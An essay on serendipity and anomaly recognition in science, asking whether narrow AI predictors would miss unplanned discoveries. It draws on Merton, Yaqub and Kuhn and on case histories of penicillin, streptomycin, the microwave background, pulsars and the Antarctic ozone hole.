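# Serendipity and anomaly recognition in research: does noticing the unexpected require general understanding?

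## What serendipity is and why it matters for narrow AI

Serendipity in research is a valuable discovery that the researcher wasn't looking for but recognized as important. The usual examples are penicillin and the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Sociologists have studied such discoveries since the 1940s, largely because they affect the question of whether governments should steer research toward set goals. They now matter for artificial intelligence too. Much of the AI that scientists use consists of narrow predictors, systems trained to predict or optimize one kind of output in one domain, such as the shape of a protein or the yield of a reaction. If recognizing an unplanned discovery takes broad knowledge of the world, research that relies on narrow predictors may produce valuable results and discard them.

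### A laboratory that discards an antibiotic

A hypothetical automated laboratory develops bacteria to mass-produce a biochemical. The instructions for making the biochemical are on plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria can take up. Robots build each plasmid, insert it into bacteria, grow the culture and measure the yield, all without human handling. A reinforcement-learning algorithm picks the next designs, adjusting its choices to raise a numerical score, which here is the yield. After some months, the laboratory has a high-yield recipe ready for a factory.

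Suppose that one failed design along the way coded for a powerful new antibiotic. It killed all the bacteria that were meant to make the product, so the analysis recorded a yield of 0%, and the algorithm dropped the design and avoided similar sequences for the rest of the run. That was the correct choice given the design's score. But nobody learned that the antibiotic existed, and it might have been worth far more than the recipe.

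The yield figure is zero both when a living culture makes nothing and when the culture has died. A biomass measurement could tell the two apart, because it would drop to zero only if the culture had died. The laboratory may well have had that measurement on file, but the score didn't depend on it. Someone who saw the biomass reading would still have had to rule out ordinary reasons for engineered bacteria to die, such as a failed incubator, a contaminated medium, or a protein that clogs the cell. They would also have had to know that medicine badly needs substances that kill bacteria, and a table of yields would not include that information.

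Two assumptions in the design cause the loss. One is that a single number can represent what the owners want. An inquisitive scientist wants something closer to "a useful discovery of some kind", and nobody has a good way to write that as a score, although some researchers have tried rewarding algorithms for encountering surprises. The other assumption is that the laboratory's existing instruments are enough to find the answer. If the failed plasmid had produced a superb dye that only a special camera could detect, and the laboratory had no such camera, a better score would not have helped. Andre Geim won a Nobel Prize for work on graphene that began with Scotch tape, which few people would have included in an automated materials laboratory. The physicist Freeman Dyson counted about twenty scientific revolutions driven by new tools over five centuries, and six or seven driven by new concepts.

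The missing camera would hamper a very knowledgeable AI confined to that room as much as it hampers the yield optimizer. Only the problem with the score involves breadth of knowledge.

### What counts as serendipity

Horace Walpole coined the word "serendipity" in 1754, after reading a fairy tale about three princes of Serendip, an old name for Sri Lanka. The princes kept discovering things they weren't looking for, "by accidents and sagacity". In one episode, a prince infers that a mule blind in its right eye has walked the road ahead of them, because something has cropped the grass only on the left side, where it grew worse. Copeland (2019) takes Walpole's phrase "by accidents and sagacity" as her starting point in *On serendipity in science*. His definition therefore joined chance to expertise from the beginning, as an essay in American Scientist points out, but the popular sense of a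 lucky accident leaves out the expertise.

Louis Pasteur made the same point in 1854 when he said that chance favours only the prepared mind. His example, which Yaqub (2016) quotes at length in *Serendipity*, was the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted, who saw a compass needle swing when a current ran through a nearby wire. Ørsted knew where the earth's magnetism should have held the needle. His preparation was rather specific, a physicist's expectation about a physical instrument. Much of the disagreement about narrow AI is over whether a prepared mind needs deep knowledge of one subject or some knowledge of many, and Pasteur's remark leaves that question open.

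The sociologist Robert Merton brought the term into social science and in 1948 gave it a technical definition. He wrote that serendipity begins with an "unanticipated, anomalous, and strategic datum" that can lead to a new theory or extend an old one. *Unanticipated* means that the researcher was testing something else. *Anomalous* means that the observation conflicts with accepted theory or established facts. *Strategic* means that it has implications for theory in general, which Merton said depends more on what the observer brings to the datum than on the datum itself. The dead culture in the imagined laboratory was unanticipated, and it was anomalous given a forecast of how well the bacteria should grow. It would have been strategic only to an observer who knew what antibiotics are for.

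Yaqub went through Merton's unpublished archive and collected 118 examples of discoveries that someone had called serendipitous. Yaqub sorted them into four types, based on whether the researcher was looking for the answer to a defined problem and what the finding turned out to solve.

| Type | What the researcher was doing | What the finding solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Working on a defined problem | A different problem | Investigators asking whether an enemy bombing had exposed soldiers to mustard gas in 1943 saw white blood cell counts fall, which led to chemotherapy |
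| Mertonian | Working on a defined problem | The same problem, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear, after a decade of trying to make rubber withstand heat, let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
| Bushian | Exploring, or not doing research at all | A problem that already existed | Constantin Fahlberg, studying sugars in general, noticed a sweet taste on his hands and found saccharin |
| Stephanian | Exploring, or not doing research at all | A problem that nobody had yet posed | Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask in 1903 and its fragments held together; safety glass for cars came later |

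Yaqub required only that each story be plausible, so his types describe how serendipity can happen but not how often each type occurs. They do help show which discoveries narrow AI might miss, namely those whose value its score doesn't measure. The lost antibiotic is one of these, and it is a Walpolian case. Goodyear's accident would have shown up in an optimizer's score because heat-resistant rubber was already the target, but a score for detecting bombings would not have included the fall in white blood cells. Fahlberg and Bénédictus had no defined problem, and a narrow predictor cannot run without one.

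Yaqub also describes four mechanisms behind such discoveries, one of which starts from error. Many biologists had irradiated bacteria with ultraviolet light and counted the survivors. The careful ones always worked under the same lighting, so they never found out that daylight changes the count. Albert Kelner and Renato Dulbecco discovered the effect because they were less careful about where they left their plates, which were sometimes near a window. The biologist Salvador Luria called this "controlled sloppiness", meaning a little disorder that the experimenter can later identify as the cause of a strange result. A robot is less likely to make this kind of discovery because it tends to put the plates in the same place every time.

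Copeland argues that a discovery can be called serendipitous only in hindsight, because the term requires a valuable outcome. As a result, the historical record contains many accidents that someone recognized and very few that everyone missed, since missed discoveries seldom lead to publications. A list of successes therefore cannot show how good human researchers are at recognizing valuable accidents, which matters when comparing them with machines.

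### Anomalies, according to Kuhn

An anomaly is a result that departs from what the researcher, theory or model expected. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn explained in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists in a mature field work within a paradigm, a shared body of theory, methods and model solutions that tells them what an experiment should produce. Only someone who holds those expectations can notice a result that violates them, and more exact expectations reveal smaller violations. Discovery begins when scientists notice an anomaly, continues as they explore the area around it at length, and ends when they have adjusted the theory so that the result is expected. Scientists don't pursue most anomalies this far, which Kuhn thought reasonable because a scientist who stopped to examine every one would seldom finish anything important.

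His account favours specialists at the start of the process. If exact expectations expose anomalies, a narrow predictor that forecasts one quantity very accurately is well placed to detect a departure from its forecast. Working out what the departure means, and deciding that it deserves months of attention when a hundred others do not, requires abilities other than accurate prediction.

### Four steps of recognition

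Recognizing a discovery can be divided into four jobs, which may not all need the same knowledge. The first is noticing that something is odd. The second is attribution, which means deciding whether the oddity is a real effect or an artifact of the instrument, the data processing or a mistake. The third is judging its significance, and the fourth is following it up.

In the 1950s the physician Lewis Thomas wanted to know whether proteases, enzymes that break down proteins, cause the tissue damage of rheumatic fever. He injected several of them into rabbits. None produced the lesions he was looking for, but within hours of an injection of papain, a protease from papaya, the rabbits' ears flopped over (Bashyam, 2007, *Lewis Thomas and droopy rabbit ears*).

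Noticing this required no scientific knowledge, only some familiarity with rabbits. Thomas also had better evidence than most people get that papain was the cause. The ears straightened after three or four days and wilted again when he repeated the injection, and when he examined them, much of the cartilage matrix had disappeared. The finding mattered because papain also attacked the cartilage in joints, and the damage resembled arthritis. Over years of follow-up work, Thomas found that the drug cortisone prolonged the wilting and that vitamin A could cause it, and his team concluded that the body keeps its own cartilage-destroying enzymes contained until something releases them. Other researchers later identified enzymes of this kind that are involved in rheumatoid arthritis.

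The papain experiment failed at its original task. Software that scored each rabbit for lesions would have recorded a zero, much as the imagined laboratory did.

A second scientist, Aaron Kellner, saw the same floppy ears at almost the same time. The sociologists Bernard Barber and Renée Fox compared the two men in 1958 and, as Copeland reports, found no real difference between their first observations. Both men were surprised and curious, but Kellner had other research to pursue and did not follow the observation through to a discovery. *Serendipity in oto-rhino-laryngology* describes him as treating the ears as a funny by-product of little relevance, and classifies the case as "negative serendipity".

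The story also shows that the phrase "knowledge from outside the task" can be imprecise. Arthritis was outside Thomas's experiment but not far from his other work, since he already studied rheumatic disease and had tested cortisone on arthritic animals. A specialist with broad knowledge of one branch of medicine could have made the connection. The lost antibiotic would have required a connection between more distant fields, industrial chemistry and infectious disease, though any microbiologist could have made that one too.

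### The argument against relying on narrow AI

With the terms in place, the case against relying on narrow AI takes four lines.

1. Some major benefits of science depend on discoveries that nobody planned.
2. Recognizing such a discovery takes knowledge from outside the task that produced it.
3. Narrow predictors lack that knowledge.
4. So a society that relied on narrow AI alone would forgo those benefits.

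The key word in the first premise is "depend", because a discovery that began with an accident might also have been reached another way. The second premise treats recognition as one act, but the premise could easily be true of judging an anomaly's significance and false of noticing it. It also needs to specify how far outside the task the knowledge must lie. The third premise is close to true by definition. A broad world model is knowledge spanning many domains that lets a system work out what a result means beyond the task at hand, so a system that knew what its results would mean in other domains would have one. The key word in the conclusion is "alone".

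The argument matters in practice because several people worried about the dangers of AI have proposed doing without the most general or most autonomous systems, and have said that science would lose little. *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this case most plainly. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most tasks.) The essay claims that a specialized system like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is worth much more to humanity than large language models, and that narrow AIs working with each other and with people "could achieve almost anything for us", including new science.

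Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, makes a more elaborate case in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). He calls for halting the development of AGI and superintelligence, and in the chapter *Engineering the future* he proposes building what he calls Tool AI instead. He argues that people can get almost everything they want from AI this way. In his view, nuclear physics does not need an AI nuclear physicist because it has human ones, and biologists and chemists will make enormous gains with powerful tools. He concedes that cures for diseases will take longer and calls this "a real cost". If tools cannot provide some great benefit, he would wait for it until people can build AGI safely. Not all of his tools are narrow, since they include general systems that answer questions without acting on their own, as well as composites of several limited systems under human supervision.

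The "Scientist AI" that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) is even further from a narrow predictor. It would have two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that answers questions by estimating probabilities from those theories. It would lack agency, the pursuit of goals through action in the world. Bengio and his co-authors hold that neither forming hypotheses nor designing good experiments requires agency, and the first use they list is helping human scientists. They mention limiting an AI's knowledge to one domain as a way to make it safer, but this is separate from their proposal. The third premise therefore does not apply to Scientist AI. If serendipity poses a difficulty for it, the difficulty lies in follow-up, which requires someone to act in a laboratory.

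None of these three proposals recommends narrow AI alone. All of them keep people in the work, and two allow systems with broad knowledge. The argument applies most strongly to using only narrow AI. Hardly anyone defends that position in print, but a laboratory could drift into it by automating one task after another.

Others expect general AI to bring discoveries much faster. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI could raise the rate of major discoveries in biology at least tenfold. A tiny number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and he reads that as a sign of "skill and not random search". He argues that many of the discoveries could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria,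 yet some 25 years passed before anyone realized that it could edit genes. Successful projects were often afterthoughts that nobody had thought promising. Amodei concludes that scientists who were better at connecting what biologists already know could make hundreds more discoveries.

Of the four steps, that claim concerns judging significance, because the odd fact was known for decades before anyone saw its use. It also concerns breadth of knowledge, since the connections run between distant parts of biology. The evidence for the claim is fairly loose. Researchers who make several discoveries may owe some of their success to better laboratories and more money, and the fact that nobody saw a use for CRISPR for 25 years does not show that a better-read observer would have seen one.

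### Three replies

Defenders of narrow AI can answer that detectors plus human experts are enough, because no single mind has to take all four steps. Yaqub notes that in the work linking diabetes to the pancreas, Joseph von Mering and Oskar Minkowski removed the organ from animals, but their technician noticed flies gathering around the urine, which turned out to be full of sugar. The biochemist Peter Agre kept finding an unwanted protein in his samples and took it for a contaminant. A professor of haematology suggested that it might be a channel in the cell membrane, and Agre proved it. Software can look for anomalies in more data than any person could read and pass them to people who already have the broad knowledge. The imagined laboratory would need an alarm for cultures that die unexpectedly and a microbiologist to respond to it. On this view, the third premise is true but doesn't count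 against narrow AI.

Another reply disputes the first premise by arguing that planned research would have reached most of the same discoveries. Walter Baade and Fritz Zwicky predicted the stars we now observe as pulsars three decades before anyone found one, and George Gamow predicted the microwave background two decades before it was found. Yaqub counts both finds as serendipitous only because the observers did not know of the predictions. Accident determined who made each discovery and when. People can also search for a kind of thing on purpose once they know it is worth having. A narrow predictor with "kills bacteria" as its target would search for the antibiotic that the yield optimizer threw away. A society that gave up accidental discoveries would then lose some time, which Aguirre already accepts.

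The last reply is that even if the whole argument is right, it doesn't favour general AI, because general AI models miss anomalies too. Kellner had ample general understanding and still didn't pursue the anomaly in his rabbits. Barber and Fox attribute such failures to factors including a shortage of rabbits, fixed ideas about cartilage, a more attractive project and lack of time. More knowledge would have fixed at most one of these. An AI agent, meaning a model that takes a series of actions toward a goal, also works on an assigned task, and its developers have trained it to finish what it starts. If attention to the task makes anomalies easy to miss, a model with extensive knowledge of antibiotics can still report a yield of 0% and move on to the next plasmid without investigating.

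## Case histories: penicillin, the microwave background and others

Arguments over whether AI needs broad knowledge to recognize a discovery tend to rest on a few famous stories, nearly always including penicillin. Historians have studied the penicillin case closely enough to separate what Alexander Fleming noticed from what he understood, and they have found that the familiar version is probably wrong in at least one important detail.

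### Fleming's plate

In 1928 Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, was growing staphylococci, bacteria that infect wounds, for a textbook chapter he was preparing about them. According to Gerberi's *Alexander Fleming* (2024), he left several culture plates on his bench for about a month to see how the colonies would change at room temperature. A mould contaminated one of them. Fleming wrote in *On the Antibacterial Action of Cultures of a Penicillium* (1929) that the colonies around the mould had turned transparent and were evidently dissolving.

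Fleming then ran the tests that any good bacteriologist would have run. He grew the mould in broth and found that a good sample of the broth stopped staphylococci from growing even when diluted 800 times. He tried other moulds, including eight strains of *Penicillium*, and only one strain, which looked identical to the contaminant, had the effect, so it was not a general property of moulds. A large injection of the broth harmed a rabbit no more than plain broth did. Fleming suggested that penicillin, his name for the filtered broth, might work as an antiseptic, but the use he demonstrated at length was in the laboratory, where it suppressed the common bacteria in throat swabs and made it easier to isolate a bacillus that doctors then associated with influenza.

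Bacteriologists of Fleming's generation had all learned that one microbe can inhibit another, and they saw it happen almost weekly. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, Fleming (1945) said that this familiarity had probably hindered the study of antibiotics. He was struck by the plate that led to penicillin because colonies of a dangerous species seemed to be dissolving, and he had seen something similar before. In 1921 he had found that his own nasal mucus contained an agent, later named lysozyme, that dissolved certain bacteria. A colleague quoted in a New York Review of Books review of Gwyn Macfarlane's biography of Fleming remembered that he kept old cultures for two or three weeks and looked at each one before throwing it out. He found lysozyme that way, and he later used the same laboratory technique on penicillin.

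Fleming judged what penicillin might be good for from his experience in the First World War. At a military hospital in Boulogne, he had found that the antiseptics doctors poured into wounds killed the patient's white blood cells and left buried bacteria alive. In 1924 he found that fresh human blood killed about 95% of the staphylococci he added to it, but that all of them survived when the blood contained a little phenol, because the phenol had destroyed the white cells. Every antiseptic he tested did this at some concentration. Penicillin was the first substance he had come across that harmed bacteria more than it harmed white cells, and he said that this especially convinced him it would one day treat infections.

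Antiseptics had been Fleming's specialty for over a decade by 1928, and the plate interested him because of what he knew about them. His task didn't require that knowledge. He told his Nobel audience that the problem he was working on had nothing to do with moulds or antiseptics, which is true of the textbook chapter. A program built for the same task, classifying staphylococcus colonies, would have had no reason to know anything about white blood cells.

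Fleming's colleagues were specialists too, but they ignored the plate. Ronald Hare, who worked in the same department, recalled that he and the others glanced at it, took it for another of the curiosities Fleming was always finding, and forgot about it because their own research seemed more important. Perhaps they lacked Fleming's particular experience, or were just busy, as Aaron Kellner was when he noticed his rabbits' floppy ears.

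### Was he already looking for it?

Penicillin does not dissolve grown colonies, which is a problem for the familiar story. It stops bacteria from rebuilding their cell walls as they grow, so growing cells burst while a fully grown colony looks much the same as before. Blake (2025), in *The Penicillin Myth*, collects the failed attempts to repeat what Fleming described. In 1944 Margaret Jennings spread purified penicillin over plates of grown staphylococci and saw no change. In 1965 W. D. Foster dropped penicillin crystals directly onto colonies, also without effect. The mould often does not grow at all on a plate that is already full of bacteria. Growing the mould first and adding the bacteria afterwards reproduces Fleming's photograph, but no competent bacteriologist would knowingly use a mouldy plate.

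After he retired, Hare took up the puzzle and proposed that the mould and the bacteria had arrived at about the same time, that Fleming had not put the plate in an incubator, and that cool weather had let the mould grow ahead of the bacteria. The mould grows best at ordinary room temperature, while staphylococci grow fastest at body temperature. When Hare left such a plate on his bench for five days in cool weather, it ended up looking almost exactly like Fleming's. In later trials the method worked reliably as long as the temperature stayed below 20 °C for four or five days. According to weather records, a London heatwave ended on 28 July 1928, and over the next nine days, while Fleming was on holiday, the temperature rose above 20 °C only twice.

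The physiologist Robert Root-Bernstein started from a gap in the dates. Fleming supposedly found the plate on 3 September, but the first entry about penicillin in his notebook is from 30 October, and it records a planned experiment with the mould already growing. Root-Bernstein suggests that Fleming was testing whatever he came across for lysozyme, as he had done for years with tears, egg white, snail slime and flowers. On this account, he tried a stray mould and saw a weak effect, then ran a follow-up test that included staphylococci, which resist lysozyme. To his surprise, the mould stopped those too. The plate in the famous photograph would be one he made later as an illustration.

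The two reconstructions differ greatly on how closely the discovery was related to the work Fleming was doing. If Hare is right, Fleming was studying the appearance of colonies and came across a drug, a type of discovery Yaqub calls Walpolian. If Root-Bernstein is right, Fleming was looking for one antibacterial substance and found another. The anomaly would then have been a positive result where he expected a negative one, which fairly simple software could have flagged if it had been programmed with the fact that staphylococci resist lysozyme.

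Blake favours Root-Bernstein and compares the coincidences in Hare's version to repeated lottery wins. That comparison seems too harsh. If Gerberi is right that Fleming left the plates at room temperature on purpose, his failure to incubate them was no coincidence. The mould's arrival was not so unlikely either, since a mould researcher with no equipment for containing spores worked on the floor below. *Preparation of culture plates demonstrating anti-Staphylococcus aureus activity of Penicillium sp* (Ichikawa and Ishibashi, 2026) describes plates made for teaching, with bacteria and mould added within minutes of each other. The result was clearest after five days at 20 °C. These plates had far more mould than a drifting spore would supply, so they support Hare's point about temperature but don't test his whole story.

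Root-Bernstein's version also has a gap. A reader of Blake's essay pointed out on the Asimov Press site that if Fleming was searching for lysozyme that autumn, his notebooks should contain other lysozyme tests from the same weeks. Blake replied that he had not been able to see the notebooks and had relied on Hare's and Root-Bernstein's accounts of them. No record from September 1928 settles which version is correct.

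### Sixty years of seeing it and ten of leaving it alone

Other people had seen moulds hold back bacteria long before 1928. Foster and Raoult (1974), in *Early descriptions of antibiosis*, trace the observation to William Roberts, a Manchester physician who reported in 1874 that liquids with a healthy growth of *Penicillium* were hard to infect with bacteria. The following year the physicist John Tyndall exposed a tray of 100 tubes of hay, turnip and beef broth to the air. Wherever the mould grew thick, the bacteria died or went dormant and sank to the bottom. Both men were studying how germs in the air spoil liquids, and they described the effect as a struggle for existence between organisms. Neither proposed a medicine, understandably, since doctors still disputed whether bacteria caused disease.

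Later observers did think of medical uses. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, the Oxford pathologist Howard Florey (1945) lists demonstrations of microbes inhibiting one another from 1887 onwards and says that the literature contains numerous suggestions for using the effect against disease. So people had noticed the effect and judged it significant decades before Fleming. Florey thought they lacked chemical expertise. Bacteriologists could show that a microbe made something useful, but they could not extract it, and until about 1940 few of them worked with anyone who could.

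Florey also mentions two cases that resemble the imagined laboratory that discarded an antibiotic. Researchers investigating pellagra, a disease of malnutrition, purified two substances from moulds, noticed only incidentally that they were antibacterial, and did not explore them further. Chemists had known of a crystalline compound from the wallflower for many years without realizing that it killed bacteria, although the Romans had recommended the plant for wounds.

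Fleming and his assistants could not concentrate penicillin, which he put down to their being bacteriologists and not chemists. Two young doctors who tried to extract it found that it soon lost its activity, and that injected animals passed it in their urine within two hours, before it had time to work. Fleming never made the obvious test of infecting mice with a lethal dose of bacteria and injecting some of them with the penicillin broth. Macfarlane calculated that the broth would have been strong enough. In Sheffield around 1930, the pathologist Cecil Paine cured several eye infections with crude penicillin but did not publish the results. Wainwright and Swan (1986), in *C.G. Paine and the Earliest Surviving Clinical Records of Penicillin Therapy*, conclude that nobody did much with penicillin's medical potential between 1929 and 1940.

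The biochemist Ernst Chain restarted work on penicillin almost by mistake. After working out for Florey how lysozyme attacks bacteria, he was reading about two hundred papers on similar substances when he came across Fleming's. He took penicillin for "a sort of mould lysozyme". A careful reading would have corrected him, because Fleming had reported that penicillin dissolves in alcohol, and Chain knew that lysozyme, a protein, does not. Chain and his colleague Norman Heatley overcame penicillin's instability with freeze-drying, which was then new. In May 1940 Florey gave eight mice a lethal dose of streptococci and treated four of them with the extract. The next day the treated mice were healthy and the others were dead.

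With penicillin, noticing the anomaly and identifying its cause required a bacteriologist, and judging its significance required one who had worked on wounds. Only the follow-up required another discipline, biochemistry, which a team supplied. Fleming did not need to know biochemistry, but someone who did had to read his paper, and that did not happen for nine years.

### Waksman's search

Selman Waksman, a soil microbiologist at Rutgers, also began with an accident. In a lecture posted online by the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, he explains that his laboratory normally diluted soil a million times so that its microbes would grow as separate colonies. Occasionally someone diluted it too little, and he was surprised to see that some colonies on the crowded plates stopped their neighbours from growing.

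From 1939, Waksman searched systematically for soil microbes that kill bacteria. *High-Throughput Screening of Biodiversity for Antibiotic Discovery* describes how his staff grew soil bacteria on a plate, covered them with a layer of jelly seeded with the bacterium they wanted to kill, and looked for clear patches. Since penicillin already worked against one large class of bacteria, they looked for substances that would kill the other. In Time's *Medicine* column, Waksman gave the numbers for the search that led to streptomycin, the first effective drug against tuberculosis. His laboratory tested about 10,000 cultures, of which 1,000 killed bacteria in preliminary tests and 100 looked promising in later ones. It isolated ten substances, including streptomycin.

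A narrow predictor could do most of this work, because once someone has decided to search for substances that kill bacteria, the clear patch measures success. The method was very productive. *Antibiotic Discovery* reports that over 90% of clinical antibiotics come from actinomycetes, the group of soil bacteria Waksman concentrated on. This supports the reply that planned research can find what accidents find, at least once an accident or a theory has shown people what to look for. But the method could only find substances that fast-growing soil bacteria make in quantity, and eventually it kept finding the same ones.

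Waksman's laboratory also rejected a valuable compound. Actinomycin, the first antibiotic it purified, killed infected animals as fast as it killed the bacteria, so Waksman put it aside, which was right given what he was looking for. More than a decade later, a German group reported that a related form acted on Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. Waksman thought the study superficial, but it prompted him to look for a less toxic version. He found actinomycin D, which proved effective against a kidney cancer in children and became a standard tool for studying how cells read their genes. The laboratory could go back to actinomycin because it had isolated and described the compound, which would have been much harder if the only record had been a yield of 0% in a table.

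### The microwave background

In the early 1960s Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, radio astronomers at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, took over a horn-shaped antenna that the company had built for satellite communication. They wanted to measure faint radio emission from the halo around our galaxy. Astronomers usually measure a source by pointing a telescope at it, then beside it, and subtracting the second reading from the first. That doesn't work for emission that fills the whole sky, so Penzias and Wilson had to know exactly how much noise came from the air, the ground and the antenna. In 1964 they checked their equipment at a wavelength of 7.35 cm, where the galaxy should have contributed almost nothing.

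Radio astronomers express noise as a temperature, in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). Penzias and Wilson (1965), in *A Measurement of Excess Antenna Temperature at 4080 Mc/s*, gave this budget:

| Source of noise | Temperature (K) |
|---|---|
| Total with the antenna pointing straight up | 6.7 |
| Atmosphere | 2.3 |
| Electrical losses in the antenna | 0.8 |
| Ground radiation leaking in from behind | less than 0.1 |
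| Left over | 3.5, give or take 1.0 |

Penzias and Wilson measured the atmosphere's contribution to the antenna noise by tilting the antenna, because a slanting line of sight passes through more air. They compared the total noise with a reference source cooled with liquid helium, which few radio astronomers used at the time. Without that reference, they could not have trusted a discrepancy of a few kelvins.

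Penzias and Wilson then spent most of a year trying to get rid of the excess noise in their antenna. They pointed the horn at New York City and found no sign that the city was the source. Noise from a source in the solar system should have changed with the seasons, and noise from charged particles released by a high-altitude nuclear test in 1962 should have declined, but the level stayed the same from July 1964 to April 1965. They covered the antenna's riveted joints with aluminium tape. They also removed a pair of pigeons roosting in the horn and cleaned out the droppings, which lowered the noise only slightly. Wilson said in his 1978 Nobel lecture that for a time they lived with the problem and worked on measurements that it didn't affect.

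Penzias and Wilson needed great skill within one specialty to notice the excess noise. It is the kind of anomaly that Kuhn's account predicts, visible only to people with very exact expectations, and a program given the same noise budget could have flagged it. They used a wider range of facts to look for its source, from pigeons to bomb tests, but these all concerned things that might affect the antenna, and Penzias and Wilson could not identify the noise from them.

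Penzias and Wilson learned the explanation for their antenna's noise through gossip. Penzias mentioned the noise to Bernard Burke, a radio astronomer at MIT, while they were talking about something else. Burke had heard from a colleague about a talk by Jim Peebles, a young theorist in Robert Dicke's group at Princeton, less than an hour's drive from the antenna. Peebles had calculated that if the universe began hot and dense, cooled radiation from that time should still fill space. Penzias telephoned Dicke, and the two groups published their papers side by side in 1965. Penzias and Wilson reported the measurement and left the cosmology to the Princeton group. Wilson later explained that they had taken no part in the theory and thought their result might hold up even if the theory did not.

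One group noticed the radiation and another group, in a different field, interpreted it, which is how the combination of detectors and human experts is supposed to work. It worked here because two people happened to talk. Penzias and Wilson had known about the anomaly for most of a year, and nothing in their own work would have led them to Peebles.

If Penzias and Wilson had given up on their noise, astronomers would probably still have discovered the microwave background about a year later. Two members of Dicke's group, Peter Roll and David Wilkinson, were already building a receiver to look for the radiation when Penzias called. They finished it and in 1966 published a measurement of 3.0 K at a different wavelength.

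The earlier misses delayed the discovery for far longer. In 1941 the Canadian astronomer Andrew McKellar used starlight to measure how energetic the cyanogen molecules in an interstellar cloud were, and calculated a temperature of about 2.3 K. The background radiation was warming them. A standard 1950 textbook gave the figure but described its meaning as very restricted. In 1957 Tigran Shmaonov, in the Soviet Union, measured a uniform background of 4 K, give or take 3, and published it in a journal about instruments. In 1961 Edward Ohm, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, added up the expected noise in the horn antenna that Penzias and Wilson later used. His total was about 3 K below what he measured, but his margins of error were wide enough to cover the gap, so he had no clear anomaly to explain.

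A theory that could have explained these numbers already existed. Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman, who worked with George Gamow, had predicted a background temperature of about 5 K in 1948. At least one person had enough breadth to connect McKellar's measurement with the theory and still missed the discovery. The astronomer Fred Hoyle recalled telling Gamow in 1956 that the universe could not have a background as warm as Gamow was then claiming, because McKellar's measurement ruled out anything above 3 K. Hoyle used the measurement to argue against the prediction, and he also disliked the theory behind it.

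Two Soviet theorists, Andrei Doroshkevich and Igor Novikov, came even closer to identifying the microwave background. In 1964 they wrote that the Bell antenna was the right instrument for detecting the radiation, and they looked up Ohm's paper. Ohm had used "sky temperature" to mean the noise from the atmosphere alone, but they thought it included radiation from space. They subtracted the atmosphere's contribution and concluded that almost nothing was left. They had the theory and the right paper, but missed the radiation because they misunderstood one engineering term.

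### A student and a mile of paper

Jocelyn Bell Burnell discovered pulsars in 1967 in data that her group had chosen not to analyse by computer. She was a graduate student at Cambridge, using a new radio telescope to find quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies. Quasars flicker at radio wavelengths as their signals pass through gas streaming from the sun, so her supervisor, Antony Hewish, had designed the telescope to record rapid changes. It produced about 30 metres of chart paper a day, and she read all of it by eye. She later explained that the group wanted to get to know the telescope first, and that a person can recognize different kinds of signals that would be hard to program a computer to recognize.

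After some weeks, Jocelyn Bell could tell a flickering quasar from interference at a glance. Then she found a patch of what she called "scruff", about half an inch long, that looked like neither, and she remembered seeing something like it before from the same part of the sky. The scruff appeared in the middle of the night, when the telescope was facing away from the sun and quasars should hardly have flickered. It also arrived about four minutes earlier each day, as the stars do, which would not be expected of interference from human activity. In November she finally caught it on a faster recorder, which showed a series of pulses 1.3 seconds apart.

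Hewish at first thought the pulses must be man-made. The group considered radar reflected from the moon, satellites in odd orbits and a large metal building near the telescope. A second telescope also picked up the pulses, and a colleague used the way they spread out across frequencies to show that they came from far beyond the solar system but inside our galaxy. Bell Burnell then found another source in a different part of the sky, which made it much less likely that the pulses were signals from a distant civilization. Within a year or so, astronomers agreed that pulsars are rapidly spinning neutron stars, the very dense remains of exploded stars.

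The first step, noticing the scruff, took a good memory and familiarity with one instrument's charts. A program that sorted signals only into quasars and interference would most likely have labelled the scruff as interference. But a program with a third category, for signals that fit neither description and come back to the same place in the sky, could have brought it to her attention. The software on modern telescopes may or may not do this. It took astronomers, all of them in or near her own field, to work out what the signal came from and why it mattered.

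Jocelyn Bell, who noticed a pulsar in the summer of 1967, may not have been the first. That same summer, Charles Schisler, a US Air Force sergeant at a missile-warning radar in Alaska, noticed a faint recurring signal that arrived four minutes earlier each day. He knew enough navigation to realize that stars do the same, and he traced the signal to the Crab Nebula, where astronomers soon found a pulsar. His work was secret, and he told the story publicly only in 2007.

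### The ozone data NASA kept

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks harmful ultraviolet light. A NASA satellite had been measuring it worldwide since 1978, but NASA had announced no such loss. A story soon spread that the agency's software had discarded the low readings because its programmers had assumed they were impossible. The story has become a standard warning against letting computers clean data.

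The NASA scientists give a different account. Richard McPeters, who worked on the satellite data, explained that the software kept readings below 180 units but flagged them as possible errors, because nobody had reliably measured values that low before 1983. In 1984, before the British paper came out, his group noticed a sudden increase in flagged readings from the previous October, all of them over Antarctica. They compared these with measurements from the American station at the South Pole, which reported a normal amount, about 300 units. The station's figures later turned out to be wrong. The group decided that the satellite was right and submitted a paper on the low ozone to a summer 1985 conference, but Farman's team published first.

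The detector worked, and the flag reached people who knew a great deal about ozone. They took time to work out what had caused the flagged readings because their two instruments disagreed and the one they had reason to trust was faulty. A reliable second station would have helped them much more than broader knowledge.

The British team had measured ozone at the same place since the 1950s, so they could compare each October with earlier ones. A threshold for single readings detects a gradual decline only after the decline has gone a long way. Farman also held back for several seasons, partly because he expected NASA to have seen any real change, and he waited until a newer instrument had confirmed the readings. By then the significance was plain, because chemists had warned since 1974 that the chlorine in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone. The chemistry that destroys it over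 Antarctica turned out to differ from what either they or Farman had proposed.

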